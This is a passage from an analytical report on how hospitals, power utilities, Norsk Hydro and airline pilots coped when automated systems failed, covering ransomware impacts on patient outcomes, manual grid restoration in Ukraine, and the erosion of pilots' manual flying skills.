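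Two other findings seem to conflict with the Medicare result. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) found that during a 2017 ransomware outbreak in England's National Health Service, infected hospitals admitted about 6 percent fewer patients a day, but mortality did not differ from normal. That attack lasted less than a day. Straw and colleagues also describe a comparison of years with and without an attack, which found no difference in deaths, injury severity or length of stay. However, a single hospital would have difficulty detecting a rise in mortality from 3.7 to 5 percent, because by the usual rule of thumb a study needs about 4,000 patients in each period to detect it reliably.

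The Medicare estimate does not apply directly to children, women in labour or working-age adults. Their risk of dying in hospital is usually lower, so the same disruption would probably add fewer deaths per 1,000. The draft found a larger increase among Black patients, of 2.2 to 2.3 percentage points. It also found that patients admitted in the first week of an attack were 0.43 to 0.54 percentage points more likely to die, but attacked hospitals may have been receiving a different mix of patients by then.

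Official incident reports are unlikely to fill these gaps. Staff normally report errors through the hospital's computers, so they lose the reporting system just when errors become more likely. Some staff wrote on Reddit that they feared for their jobs if they reported problems.

### Patients who go elsewhere

A hospital working on paper turns patients away to reduce demand to a level it can handle. In the first week of an attack, according to the draft, hospitals treated 26 percent fewer emergency patients who arrived by ambulance. Whether turning patients away works depends on how far away the next hospital is.

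*What happens to rural hospitals during a ransomware attack?* (2024) used the same attack database and found that the nearest unattacked hospital was four to seven times farther from a rural victim than from an urban one. Emergency visits fell by 10.0 percent at rural hospitals and 19.3 percent at urban ones, so rural emergency staff appear to have had less relief, presumably because their patients had no other hospital nearby. Outpatient visits, which can often wait, fell more at rural hospitals (35.3 percent) than at urban ones (22.0 percent).

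In cities, a ransomware attack on one hospital puts strain on others nearby. On 1 May 2021 ransomware hit a San Diego health system with four hospitals that handled about a quarter of the county's inpatients. Its clinicians worked on paper and the disruption lasted four weeks. In *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US*, Dameff, Tully and colleagues (2023) compared the four weeks before, during and after the attack at two nearby emergency departments whose computers were working.

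Daily visits rose from 218 to 251, and ambulance arrivals over the four weeks rose from 1,741 to 2,354. The median wait for a treatment area went from 21 to 31 minutes. The number of people who left before a clinician saw them more than doubled, from 158 to 360. Confirmed strokes increased from 22 to 47, because several of the attacked hospitals normally received stroke patients, but the median time from arrival to a brain scan was almost unchanged, at 18 minutes compared with 19. The departments apparently protected their most urgent patients from the delays.

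There was no comparison city, and visits were still at 239 a day in the month after the attack, so the attack may not have caused all of the growth. Ambulance arrivals did return to a level statistically indistinguishable from the one before the attack, so diversion is a convincing explanation for most of their increase. *Ransomware Attacks, ED Visits and Inpatient Admissions in Targeted and Nearby Hospitals* (2024), by Abouk and Powell, covers attacks across California from 2014 to 2020. Emergency visits at nearby hospitals rose by as much as 7.1 percent, in the third week, according to HealthDay's *Drop in ED Visits, Admissions Seen in Hospitals Targeted by Ransomware*.

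The evidence on deaths at neighbouring hospitals is mixed. Pham, Loo and colleagues (2024), in *Ransomware Cyberattack Associated With Cardiac Arrest Incidence and Outcomes*, studied untargeted hospitals near an attack. Among people whose hearts had stopped outside hospital, survival with good brain function fell from 40 to 4.5 percent, as reported by Straw and colleagues. Such cases are rare, so a few patients can change the percentage greatly, but cardiac arrest is also where a longer ambulance journey would matter most.

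Neprash and colleagues found no significant rise in deaths among Medicare patients already admitted to neighbouring hospitals. For hospitals in the same referral region, the estimated change was a rise of 0.13 points, with a plausible range from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4. That range rules out an effect as large as the one at the attacked hospitals but allows a small one, which could still mean many deaths because the neighbours treat so many more people. The finding does not contradict the cardiac arrest result, since patients who die in an ambulance or an emergency room are never admitted.

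### Ireland in 2021 and London in 2024

Sending patients elsewhere is much harder when hospitals across the whole country have lost their systems. In May 2021 a ransomware attack on Ireland's national health service disabled all its clinical and non-clinical systems, according to *Cybersecurity as it relates to perfusion*.

Radiotherapy was among the services that could not simply move to paper. A patient receives the total dose in many small portions called fractions, on a fixed schedule. The linear accelerator that delivers them works from a digital plan, and staff need the record of earlier fractions to know how much radiation the patient has already had. Nobody can aim and time a radiation beam by hand, so manual coverage for this work is close to zero, however experienced the staff.

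Waiting is harmful too, because surviving tumour cells multiply during a gap in treatment. Straw and colleagues cite five Irish patients whose radiotherapy was interrupted by the attack, which risked reducing the chance of controlling their tumours. Five cases cannot show how many people relapsed as a result, and that number may not be known for years. To prepare for an attack, a radiotherapy service needs a protected copy of its treatment records and access to a machine on another network.

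Cancer staff at another hospital had to decide which patients could wait for chemotherapy. They adopted a written framework for what they called ethical rationing, which gave priority to patients whose organs were in danger or whose pain was getting worse. Visits to the infusion centre initially fell by 63 percent.

In June 2024 attackers hit Synnovis, a company that runs laboratories for several large London hospitals. The hospitals were not attacked, but they depended on Synnovis to match blood for transfusion, which involves identifying the patient's blood group, checking for antibodies that could attack donated cells and choosing a suitable unit. Without their usual systems, laboratory staff had to do much of this by hand and could not keep up.

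Hospitals can avoid the delay by giving type O blood, particularly O negative, which almost any patient can receive. With laboratory work limited, they did this more often and used more of a scarce supply. For example, if a hypothetical hospital normally gives type O in 15 percent of transfusions and the figure rises to 45 percent, its stock lasts a third as long. The health service appealed for type O donors, and Straw and colleagues describe a national blood shortage that delayed life-saving operations. They also cite reports of 170 incidents of patient harm from cancelled transfusions and surgery, and one confirmed death.

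A hospital with plenty of paper forms and every nurse trained to use them would still have had to cancel operations, because its manual capacity was limited by a laboratory that belonged to another organisation. Substituting type O blood also affected hospitals far from London, because they draw on the same national supply.

### Staff who had never charted on paper

Several of these accounts mention younger staff who had never worked without computers. The most direct evidence comes from a US trauma centre that lost its electronic information system for two months. *Impact of Trauma Hospital Ransomware Attack on Surgical Residency Training* (2018) surveyed 29 residents (doctors in specialist training) and interviewed senior surgeons. The residents found the shutdown very stressful, and the study concluded that these "digital natives" lacked the adaptability to handle a paper-based workflow.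 Senior surgeons had to put more effort into teaching them.

This looks like never-skilling, but the study is based on opinions. It did not count errors or compare older and younger doctors on the same tasks, and a resident who struggles on paper may just be inexperienced at medicine. Younger nurses on Reddit similarly wrote that older colleagues coped better with the return to paper and did not understand their distress.

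In *When is digital documentation at its best?*, Swedish operating-theatre nurses who were used to electronic records said they were unsure how they would document care if the systems stopped. They had received training when the software arrived, but later training, including for new employees, depended on how competent their colleagues were or on individual interest.

The quick adjustment in Oberhausen suggests that staff can learn simple parts of paper charting, such as copying a prescription correctly, in a few days. Running a trauma case without electronic results, images or order sets is harder, and the US trauma centre could rely on senior surgeons to teach it. As those surgeons retire, hospitals lose the people who remember how to work this way. Bainbridge feared the same loss in automated plants.

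### What hospitals prepare

None of these studies compares death rates at well-prepared and badly prepared hospitals, but there is a hint that preparation could help. Dameff and colleagues relay reports from San Diego clinicians that the disruption was worst in the first two weeks, before the hospitals had improvised workarounds. A hospital with workarounds ready should be able to avoid some of this early disruption, though it would still lack its scanners and old records.

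Hillel Yaffe Medical Center, a general hospital in Israel, drew up a checklist after a ransomware attack. *When all computers shut down* (Abbou, Kessel and colleagues, 2024) recommends that each department keep blank paper records, that staff train in manual work and that a senior doctor be present at every station. Senior doctors can help with younger staff's inexperience, but they are the hardest to replace, and a hospital may not be able to keep one at every station for a month. The hospital could no longer see its appointments, so it treated whoever arrived, which risks missing the patients who most need a reminder to come.

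Children's National Hospital in Washington has a "Code Dark" for cyberattacks, which begins with an instruction to staff to disconnect their workstations. SecureWorld describes the code as a way to tell everyone at once what to do. This helps a night supervisor who might otherwise hesitate, unsure whether they are allowed to disconnect machines.

In *Insights From a Clinically Orientated Workshop on Health Care Cybersecurity*, clinicians recalled the chaos of switching to paper prescribing while on call overnight, with no clear leader or defined protocol. They proposed treating a cyberattack as a major incident, like a fire or a bombing, with pre-packed kit bags and cards describing each person's job. A withdrawal drill on a weekday morning, when managers and senior doctors are in the building, would not test whether night staff could find the bags.

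## Factories and power grids run by hand after cyberattacks

Some organisations have gone back to manual work after a cyberattack with far less harm than the hospitals suffered. In December 2015 attackers cut off about 225,000 electricity customers in Ukraine, and crews operated switches by hand to restore supply within six hours. In March 2019 ransomware hit the Norwegian aluminium company Norsk Hydro, and four of its five business areas kept production close to normal. Much of what the staff needed in these cases was still there because nobody had yet replaced it, or because one employee did not trust the computers. Good planning explains only a small part of either result.

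### How the Ukrainian operators lost remote control

A distribution company takes electricity from the high-voltage grid and delivers it to homes and businesses through substations. Circuit breakers at each substation connect or disconnect the lines. At the three Ukrainian companies, operators could open or close these breakers from a control room by clicking on a screen. The command travelled over the company's network to a converter at the substation, which passed it to the equipment.

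The attackers had been inside the companies' networks for at least six months. They had emailed infected attachments to employees and had stolen passwords, and on 23 December they used the companies' own control software to open the breakers. *Ukraine Cyber-Induced Power Outage* (Whitehead, Owens and colleagues, 2016) describes operators who watched the cursor move across their screens and could not stop it. Staff at one company disabled an administrator account, but the attackers used a second one. Another attempt to block remote access saved only one substation. The attack took about an hour and left more than 50 substations that operators could not bring back under remote control.

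*Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by the security training institute SANS and the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre, E-ISAC, gives a lower count of at least 27 substations but says the true number was probably higher. The larger figure is more plausible, because one company, Kyivoblenergo, reported 30 of its own.

The attackers also tried to stop the companies from turning the power back on. They overwrote the software in the substation converters so that even a repaired control room could not send commands to the breakers. They wiped computers, scheduled backup power supplies to switch off, and flooded telephone lines with automated calls. Kyivoblenergo later said the calls had slowed its response. Its screens were off, and customers could not get through to report where the power had failed.

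### Six hours of switching, then months of manual operation

The operators took the whole control system offline, which stopped the attackers but also meant that the operators could not restore supply remotely. Crews drove to the substations, switched the equipment from automatic to manual mode and closed the breakers by hand, according to SANS. Kyivoblenergo had reconnected all 80,000 of its affected customers by 18:56, less than three and a half hours after the attack began. The other customers had power again within six hours.

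The manual work was small compared with what a hospital or an airline faces. SANS points out that a distribution network can keep supplying electricity after losing its control system, as long as nothing opens a breaker. Once a crew had closed the breakers at one substation, it could leave for the next. Unlike Delta's backlog of crew changes, this backlog did not create more work.

A utility needs more crews to operate its substations by hand when they are farther apart. Suppose it has six hours to close the breakers at 50 substations. If each visit takes an hour, including travel, it needs nine crews. If each takes three hours, it needs 25. Marty Edwards, who directed the US government's response team for industrial control systems, told the energy news service E&E News that manual control is easier for a utility in one small region than for one scattered across several states.

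The companies restored supply but were still running under constraints two months later, according to ICS-CERT's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016), an alert from Edwards's team based on interviews in Ukraine. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) adds that they still could not operate the substation breakers remotely. A Wired article reposted by Low (2016) reports that 16 substations no longer responded to remote commands because of the damaged converters.

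This phase was hard for the companies to sustain. Keeping one person at each of 16 substations around the clock takes 336 eight-hour shifts a week, or about 67 full-time employees. The companies may have managed with far fewer by sending someone only when a breaker had to be opened or closed, but then every ordinary fault meant another drive to a substation. A winter storm in those months could have caused a longer blackout than the attack did.

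The blackout also did little harm for reasons unrelated to the crews. *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert* (Sobczak and Behr, 2016) reports that the day was unusually mild for December, people in the affected areas were used to power cuts, and hospitals and key government buildings routinely kept backup generators.

### Norsk Hydro in 2019

Hydro produces alumina, aluminium and aluminium products, and generates hydroelectric power. On 19 March 2019 the company discovered ransomware on its network and isolated its plants from one another. *Ransomware taught key lessons*, a feature from the Norwegian safety regulator Havtil, recounts that nobody could reach a printer, so staff posted a handwritten warning at the main entrance telling colleagues not to turn on their PCs.

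Hydro reported that four of its five business areas, Bauxite & Alumina, Primary Metal, Rolled Products and Energy, kept production near normal, although with "work-intensive workarounds and manual procedures". The fifth, Extruded Solutions, had the worst disruption and the largest losses. Its plants push heated aluminium through a shaped opening to make long profiles, such as those in window frames.

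BTW Media's *Norsk Hydro manual recovery became part of the control record*, which draws on Norsk Hydro's notices, reports that the company's Norwegian smelters and remelting plants switched to more manual operation on the first day. That day, plants in both Extruded Solutions and Rolled Products stopped temporarily because they could not connect to their production systems. Even where output was close to normal, the work may have been less safe or accurate than usual, since staff were running heavy machinery without some of the usual safeguards.

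The business areas probably differed because some needed order information more than others. A smelter makes much the same metal every day, so its staff can carry on without knowing who will buy it. An extrusion plant makes particular shapes for particular customers, so even an experienced press operator does not know what to make without the order list. Missing information also held up shipments. A competing manufacturer told Argus Media that Hydro was still casting billets, the metal cylinders that extruders buy, but could not ship them without customers' order numbers and addresses.

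One factory, at Lichtervelde in Belgium, still had its order list because a long-serving sales manager had printed the entire order book hours before the company identified the attack. Hydro's *Employees find creative solutions in response to cyber attack* describes the printout as the foundation for a complete manual system. Havtil explains that the manager was sceptical of the IT system and printed all the orders every Monday morning for a ring binder. The attack came to light on a Tuesday; if it had come to light on a Friday, the binder would have lacked most of that week's new orders.

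Elsewhere in the company, staff took reference manuals out of filing cabinets and called in retired employees. Retired workers may remember how a plant ran before the present software, something younger colleagues never had to learn. But an employer cannot count on them, because they may be ill or unwilling, and their knowledge is useful only while the plant still has equipment they recognise.

Hydro estimated that, despite the manual work, the attack cost it 300 to 350 million Norwegian kroner (about $35 million to $40 million) in the first full week alone, mostly in lost margins and volumes at Extruded Solutions.

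### What had survived, and whether anyone had planned it

The Ukrainian crews needed breakers they could close by hand at the substations. E&E News reported that the substations still had manual controls from the Soviet era. The companies had apparently added remote control to the old equipment and left the manual controls in place. This looks like incomplete modernisation rather than a precaution against hackers, and the next round of investment might have removed the manual controls. According to the article that Low reposted, many control systems in the American grid have no manual backup.

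Some American utilities now want to keep hand-operated equipment. Kauffman's *The 'MacGyver Project'* describes an industry plan for operating the grid without its digital systems. The plan includes preserving "pistol grip handles", the switches that workers turn by hand at substations.

The crews also had to know what to do. Suzanne Spaulding, a senior official at the US Department of Homeland Security, credited people who "got in trucks and knew where to go". They had probably had recent practice restoring supply, because power cuts were common in Ukraine. If so, those power cuts had given them the kind of practice a withdrawal drill provides. A utility with few outages has to arrange that practice deliberately.

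Hydro's Lichtervelde plant had the binder because of one manager's habit of printing. If the manager had retired a year earlier, a more trusting successor might well have stopped. The company could have required the same precaution at every plant. It would have taken only some paper and a few minutes a week, although staff would have had to keep the printouts secure and up to date.

Hydro's hydropower business did not have to revert to manual operation, and it is the company's clearest example of protection by design. Havtil reports that the ransomware did not reach the control systems there because Norwegian emergency preparedness regulations require such facilities to keep them separate from a company's general IT. Separate systems can still fail or be attacked directly, and operators then need manual skills that separation gave them less reason to practise.

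### Were these firms simply not very automated?

These cases may show only that the firms had not automated very much. Fairley, in *Unplugging From Digital Controls to Safeguard Power Grids*, attributes the short Ukrainian blackouts to the grid's "relatively shallow level of digital automation". SANS warned that utilities which rely more on automation may be unable to restore large parts of their networks by hand. If that is right, the six-hour recovery does not show that a company could recover as quickly after it has replaced its old switches and no longer employs the people who used them.

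The objection is right about what protected Ukraine, but it conflates extensive automation with the loss of manual control. SANS and E-ISAC note that the three companies were attractive targets because they had automated enough for someone to open breakers remotely at many substations. A company can have extensive remote control and still be able to operate every breaker by hand. Hydro's case supports the same distinction. Its smelters and extrusion plants faced the same attack, and their different outcomes seem to have depended on how much each needed the network to do the next hour's work. However, nobody has compared plants that were otherwise alike, and Lichtervelde may have been easier to run on paper for other reasons too.

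Keeping manual controls costs money, and engineers disagree about whether it is worthwhile. Michael Assante, Tim Roxey and Andy Bochman, three specialists in grid security, argued in 2015 for putting people and non-programmable controls back on the most vital equipment. One of them recalled a worker who slept at the substation and changed settings when told to. Cris Thomas, a security strategist, told E&E News that pursuing manual operation at the expense of cyberdefence was "a step backward", and that companies should patch their systems and write safer code. The two approaches compete for the same budget. Safer code would not have helped the Ukrainian operators once the attackers had valid passwords.

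Tom Fanning, then chief executive of the American utility Southern Company, was confident that the industry could run manually, because "we used to do it". But a utility that has since cut its field staff or added substations will be able to operate a smaller share of its network by hand than it once did, even if the old methods still work.

Manual switching also works only if the equipment is intact. According to Idaho National Laboratory, the Ukrainian attackers cut off the power without doing much damage to the grid itself, though they could have done more. In the laboratory's earlier Aurora test, researchers used remote signals to throw a generator out of step with the grid until parts flew off. A crew cannot switch a wrecked generator back on, so a utility also needs spare parts or a way to supply customers from elsewhere.

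### Warnings and advice in 2025 and 2026

On 5 December 2026 the FBI warned that attackers had been running AI-enabled campaigns against several critical infrastructure sectors worldwide since at least October. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, adds that CISA had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. The victims included federal agencies, state and local governments and infrastructure organisations. The FBI did not name the attackers or the targeted agencies, and its warning is more about break-ins and stolen data than power cuts.

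In 2026 intruders disrupted automated controls at municipal water and wastewater utilities. SecurityWeek reports that they hit dozens of systems in Minnesota, but does not attribute the intrusions to AI. AI matters here mainly because it could let attackers strike many utilities at once, leaving each with less help from its neighbours.

The FBI also wants organisations to contain AI attacks automatically, according to *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026). Automatic containment disconnects equipment without waiting for someone to order it. But if it cuts off equipment that staff need, they may have to start manual work at any hour without warning, so a company that adopts it should have people ready to work manually on every shift.

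Advice on continuing to operate has become more specific. In 2025 CISA and its partners told operators to routinely test their standby systems, software backups and ability to run part of a network on its own ("islanding"). In July 2026 CISA, the Australian Signals Directorate and other agencies published guidance under the CI Fortify initiative on isolating vital systems (CISA, 2026). According to WaterISAC's *CISA, Partners Publish OT Isolation Guidance* (2026), an operator begins by identifying its vital systems and most critical customers, then sorting its networks by importance and trustworthiness.

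A water plant that isolates itself from the internet and the company's offices can still let its local controllers run the pumps. Staff have to run them by hand only if those controllers fail or an attacker is already inside them. CI Fortify treats manual work as this fallback. It also asks operators to rehearse replacing components, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational*.

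The initiative is not binding, but the law firm Crowell & Moring expects regulators, insurers and courts to refer to it after an incident (*CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience*, 2026). Under the initiative, operators should assume that telephones, internet connections and suppliers may be unreliable and that attackers may already be in the control network. The Ukrainian companies faced most of these conditions in a single afternoon. A utility is not yet prepared for them if it plans to direct its crews by mobile phone, using a map stored on the company network.

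## Airline pilots and the skills that automation erodes

A pilot whose autopilot disconnects has to take over within seconds, perhaps after hours of only watching it, whereas the Ukrainian crews had hours to drive to their substations and close the breakers. Pilots are easier to test than most workers, because researchers can switch off one system at a time in a simulator. In the most detailed of these tests, experienced airline pilots could still control the aircraft by hand fairly well, but 15 out of 16 made at least one significant error when they had to navigate without the computer.

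### What each cockpit system takes over

Flying an airliner requires reading the instruments, working out how to move the controls, and moving them. It also requires knowing where the aircraft is on its route, preparing the next step, and noticing when an instrument is wrong. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) describes how separate systems now do each of these jobs.

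The flight director calculates which control movements will keep the aircraft on its path and displays them, for example as crossbars for the pilot to follow. The autopilot makes the movements itself, and the autothrottle sets engine power. Before departure, pilots enter the whole route into the flight management computer as a series of points, courses, altitudes and speeds. The computer then tracks the aircraft's position and directs it to each point in turn. Another system monitors for failures and recommends responses.

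| System | What it does | What pilots practise less |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot and autothrottle | Move the flight controls and set engine power | Controlling the aircraft by hand |
| Flight director | Works out the control movements and displays them | Scanning the instruments and deciding how to steer |
| Flight management computer | Follows the route and sets up each new stage | Keeping track of position and planning ahead |
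| Crew alerting system | Detects failures and suggests remedies | Noticing and diagnosing a false reading |

"Manual flying" can mean several things. A pilot who disconnects the autopilot but follows the flight director along the computer's route practises little besides moving the controls. Pilots who navigate without the computer tune a receiver to radio beacons on the ground and reset it as they reach each one, so they have to follow the flight closely.

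Airlines expect pilots to keep following the flight when the computer navigates. The crew should check the computer's calculations against their own rough estimate and compare each new course with the chart. If they do, they may keep their mental skills.

### What pilots forget after four months

Casner and colleagues summarise an experiment, published in 1971, in which Mengelkoch and colleagues trained pilots to proficiency in instrument flying and tested them after four months without flying. The pilots had kept most of their ability to scan the instruments and handle the controls, but their cognitive skills had deteriorated significantly. These skills included remembering the steps of a procedure, picturing the aircraft's position, doing mental calculations and recognising an abnormal situation.

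The researchers concluded that a pilot who has learned the hand-eye skills well needs only occasional practice to keep them, but that cognitive skills need more frequent practice however well the pilot learned them. American recency rules, which limit how long a pilot may go without flying, reflect this difference. A pilot may fly alone by looking outside after almost two years without flying, but may fly on instruments, which is mentally harder, only after a break of six months or less.

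Such rules are a poor guide to airline pilots' skills because airline pilots rarely stop flying. The pilots Casner and colleagues tested had flown an average of 623 hours in the previous year, but none ever practised navigating by radio beacon alone. A worker can use an automated system full-time and still lose the skills it has made unnecessary.

### Sixteen pilots in a simulator

Casner and colleagues recruited seven captains and nine first officers who flew the Boeing 747-400 for US airlines and averaged nearly 18,000 hours of flying. Each pilot completed about five hours of tests, flying into Memphis, an airport new to most of them. The co-pilot, who was working with the researchers, carried out routine tasks on request but did not point out problems or suggest solutions.

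To test hand-eye skill, the researchers had pilots follow a programmed route with different levels of automation. They counted an error when a pilot strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed or 300 feet from an assigned altitude, or went well off course. During the arrival, pilots flying without the autopilot or flight director missed 7 of 48 speed assignments and 5 of 48 altitude assignments. With full automation, they missed 4 and 1, but the differences were not statistically significant. During the approach, the few pilots who drifted off the path noticed quickly and broke off the landing. Only two of the 16 pilots had said that they at least sometimes practised with all these aids switched off.

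The researchers then took away the flight management computer. All but one pilot could still tune the radio beacon, and all but one could fly to it, so they had not forgotten how to use the equipment. But four pilots later read aloud the chart's instruction to descend and did not descend. Between them they missed five assigned altitudes, by an average of almost 4,700 feet. Four pilots failed to set the course for the final approach, and three descended below the published minimum altitude. Seven misjudged the point at which they had to abandon the landing, and six then flew the wrong heading away from the airport. Only one pilot completed the exercise without any of these errors.

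For the third test the researchers secretly switched off the warnings that normally identify failed instruments, and introduced three faults.

| Fault | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Result of the fault | Identified the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot's altimeter lagged | 16 of 16 | 11 | 12 left the assigned altitude | 13 |
| Pilot's heading indicator was off | 15 of 16 | 10 | 6 left the assigned heading | 9 |
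| All airspeed readings were false | 16 of 16 | 15 | 15 reached the stall warning | 15 |

Almost all the pilots noticed that something was wrong, but many did not follow up. There was a correct altimeter elsewhere in the cockpit, and all five pilots who did not check it left their assigned altitude.

The false airspeed was the hardest fault because there was no correct reading to find. A wing stalls, or loses much of its lift, when it meets the air at too steep an angle, and the usual remedy is to lower the nose. The stick shaker warns of an approaching stall by shaking the control column. At the first warning, 14 pilots lowered the nose but only five increased thrust. Half of the pilots had no more than two warnings before they resolved the problem, while the others had between four and 13. Overall, 94 percent of the pilots identified the fault, but that figure does not show how long some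 of them struggled.

### Attention, practice and partial automation

About every two minutes, the researchers asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the task at hand, another aspect of the flight, or something unrelated. With full automation, 20 percent of their thoughts were unrelated to the flight, compared with 6.9 percent when the autopilot and flight director were off.

Pilots whose minds wandered more made more errors when navigating without the computer. The correlation was 0.56, so mind-wandering accounted for roughly 30 percent of the variation in these errors. Mind-wandering correlated more strongly with the number of stall warnings, at 0.76, but did not correlate significantly with errors in hand control.

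Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who stop following the flight while the computer navigates gradually lose the ability to navigate themselves. The data fit that explanation but do not prove it, because a pilot who is distracted during a test can miss a turn without having lost any skill. With only 16 pilots, the true correlation between inattention and navigation errors could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. Even so, an auditor should not assume that two employees with the same training and hours have the same manual ability, since it may depend on what each does while the system is working. Telling staff to pay closer attention may not help much. Bainbridge described how quickly people tire of watching a display on which little happens, and Casner and colleagues question whether people can be made better at monitoring.

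Seven of the pilots said their airline's recurrent training at least sometimes included puzzling instrument readings. They did no better than the other nine on any of the three faults. Casner and colleagues think the training may cover a few familiar failures and not prepare pilots for different ones. A comparison this small can detect only a large difference, and almost everyone reached the stall warning in the airspeed test, which left little room for one. Still, the result is a reason not to accept a training record as proof of ability. An auditor would learn more by giving staff a failure they had not rehearsed.

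During the missed approach, in which a pilot abandons a landing and climbs away, the pilots missed 12 of 32 speed assignments in one condition and 2 of 32 in another. This difference is hard to interpret because the paper's text and table conflict. In the text, Casner and colleagues attribute the higher error rate to partial automation, when pilots steered by hand but had the flight director and autothrottle, but their table lists the 12 errors under flying with neither aid. Werfelman (2015), in *Use It or Lose It*, a summary for the Flight Safety Foundation, reproduces both versions without resolving the conflict.

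During the arrival, pilots missed 11 of 48 speed assignments with partial automation and 7 with none. If the text is right, they may have misunderstood what the autothrottle was doing once the autopilot was off, a possibility the researchers raise. If the table is right, the likely explanation is simply that they had to manage engine power themselves at one of the busiest moments of a flight. The researchers' comment that this phase seemed to overwhelm scanning and control skills fits the table slightly better. The result is therefore weak evidence that partial automation is worse than none. It does show that error rates can differ greatly between levels of automation, so an organisation should test the particular combination of systems it expects to lose.

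### Had the pilots lost these skills?

The experiment had no comparison group of pilots who had never relied on automation, and the 16 pilots had not taken the same tests earlier in their careers. It therefore shows what they found difficult that day, but not how much skill they had lost or how much of the loss was due to automation.

The pilots had probably lost some skill. All 16 had received considerable training in radio navigation, and on average they had spent 27 percent of their flying time in aircraft without a flight management computer. That is about 4,800 hours for a pilot with the average number of flying hours, so most had probably once used radio navigation routinely. But they may have made some of the same mistakes then.

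The test was also harder than an ordinary flight in some respects. A real co-pilot would have spoken up about a missed descent, and the warning system would normally have identified the failed instruments. But the pilots had volunteered and knew researchers were watching them, so they were probably more alert than a crew midway through a long night flight.

The finding that pilots keep their hand-flying skills is less certain than it may look. The U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016) cites a 2010 Flight Safety Foundation study of 30 experienced airline pilots who flew manoeuvres using only basic instruments. The official standard required a score of 4 out of 5, but the pilots' average scores ranged from 3.2 for take-offs to 2.4 for holding patterns, the loops that aircraft fly while waiting to land. Yet 80 percent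 of the pilots said they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet.

The two studies conflict less than they first appear to. Flying a holding pattern on basic instruments takes planning as well as control, so it is not surprising that pilots did worst at it. The earlier study graded pilots against an official standard, whereas Casner and colleagues counted only fairly large deviations. Pilots can be too rusty to pass a strict test but still keep an aircraft under control. However, pilots' reports of how often they fly by hand are evidently not enough to show that they do it well.

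The results also may not apply to a new generation of pilots. Every pilot whom Casner and colleagues tested had learned to fly without a flight director, and the researchers warn that their findings may no longer hold if training places less emphasis on these basic skills. If an airline never teaches them properly, its pilots have no well-learned skill that could survive years of disuse, a problem known as never-skilling. Airbus announced in 2014 that pilots training for its new A350 would spend their first simulator session flying by hand, before learning to use the automation.

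### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 was cruising at about 35,000 feet on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit. The BEA, France's air accident investigators, concluded in its *Final Report* (2012) that ice crystals had probably blocked the pitot probes, the tubes used to measure airspeed. The speed readings became inconsistent, and the autopilot and automatic thrust control disconnected.

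The engines and flight controls still worked, and the speed on the left-hand display was wrong for only 29 seconds. Pilots can fly without airspeed readings by relying on nose angle and engine thrust. But the co-pilot who took over made large sideways movements of the control stick and raised the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds. The aircraft climbed steeply and lost speed. A continuous stall warning began 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected.

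The nose now had to come down, but the co-pilot applied full thrust and kept pulling it up. The warning sounded for 54 seconds, and neither co-pilot mentioned it. When the captain returned, about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the disconnection, killing all 228 people on board.

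Bainbridge's plant operators could arrive early to get a feel for the process before taking over. These co-pilots had to take over instantly, in turbulence, with alarms sounding and a series of messages on the screen, none of which identified the airspeed readings as the problem.

The flight director may have made matters worse. Its crossbars disappeared and then came back by themselves, at times directing the pilot to raise the nose, and the BEA thinks the co-pilot probably followed them. The stall warning was also misleading, because it stopped when the measured speed fell below 60 knots. It could start again when the co-pilot lowered the nose, so the correct action seemed to cause the alarm.

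The co-pilots had never trained in flight to hand-fly at high altitude or to handle unreliable airspeed there. Their stall exercises had taken place at around 10,000 feet, where the margin between normal flight and a stall is wider. In this respect the case looks more like never-skilling than deskilling. This gap in training also limits what can be inferred from the simulator study, which tested hand control mainly during the arrival and landing approach. A pilot may be competent in those phases but have no experience of controlling the same aircraft at high altitude.

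All three pilots had practised for unreliable airspeed in a simulator during the 2008–2009 training season. They knew the scenario in advance, and it did not produce the stream of messages they faced over the Atlantic. The BEA thinks this difference may explain why the co-pilots did not connect the lost speed readings with the procedure they had learned. Other crews who lost their speed readings in cruise had not carried out the emergency manoeuvre either, which suggests the weakness was not limited to these two pilots.

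The crew met the formal requirements. In the previous 30 days, the co-pilot at the controls had flown 61 hours but made only one landing and two take-offs. The other co-pilot had flown the outward leg to Rio partly to gain the recent experience needed to keep a rating valid. A recent-experience rule ensures that pilots fly now and then, but they can satisfy it without ever hand-flying at cruising altitude.

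On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter and fined each company €225,000, the maximum, according to Arab News' *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter*. The decision reversed a 2023 acquittal. The aviation magazine Airways reports that the court counted inadequate pilot training among the known risks the companies should have addressed sooner. Airbus (2026) announced a further appeal and noted that the ruling contradicted the public prosecutor's submissions.

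### What regulators require and what they can see

The BEA recommended regular exercises in hand-flying near a stall and recovering from one, including at high altitude. It also asked the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) to make sure training included surprises. In the summer of 2009, Air France had already added a simulator session that included high-altitude flying and stall warnings.

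In January 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued a safety alert encouraging airlines to let pilots fly by hand in training and on ordinary flights. According to *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills* (Leonidov, 2025), EASA published similar advice that year, and the FAA repeated its own in 2017.

Airlines can encourage pilots to fly by hand, but they have to use the autopilot in much of the airspace above 29,000 feet, where aircraft fly with reduced vertical separation. Pilots can practise on a clear approach to an airport, but they need a simulator to practise hand flying at the altitude where Air France 447 got into trouble.

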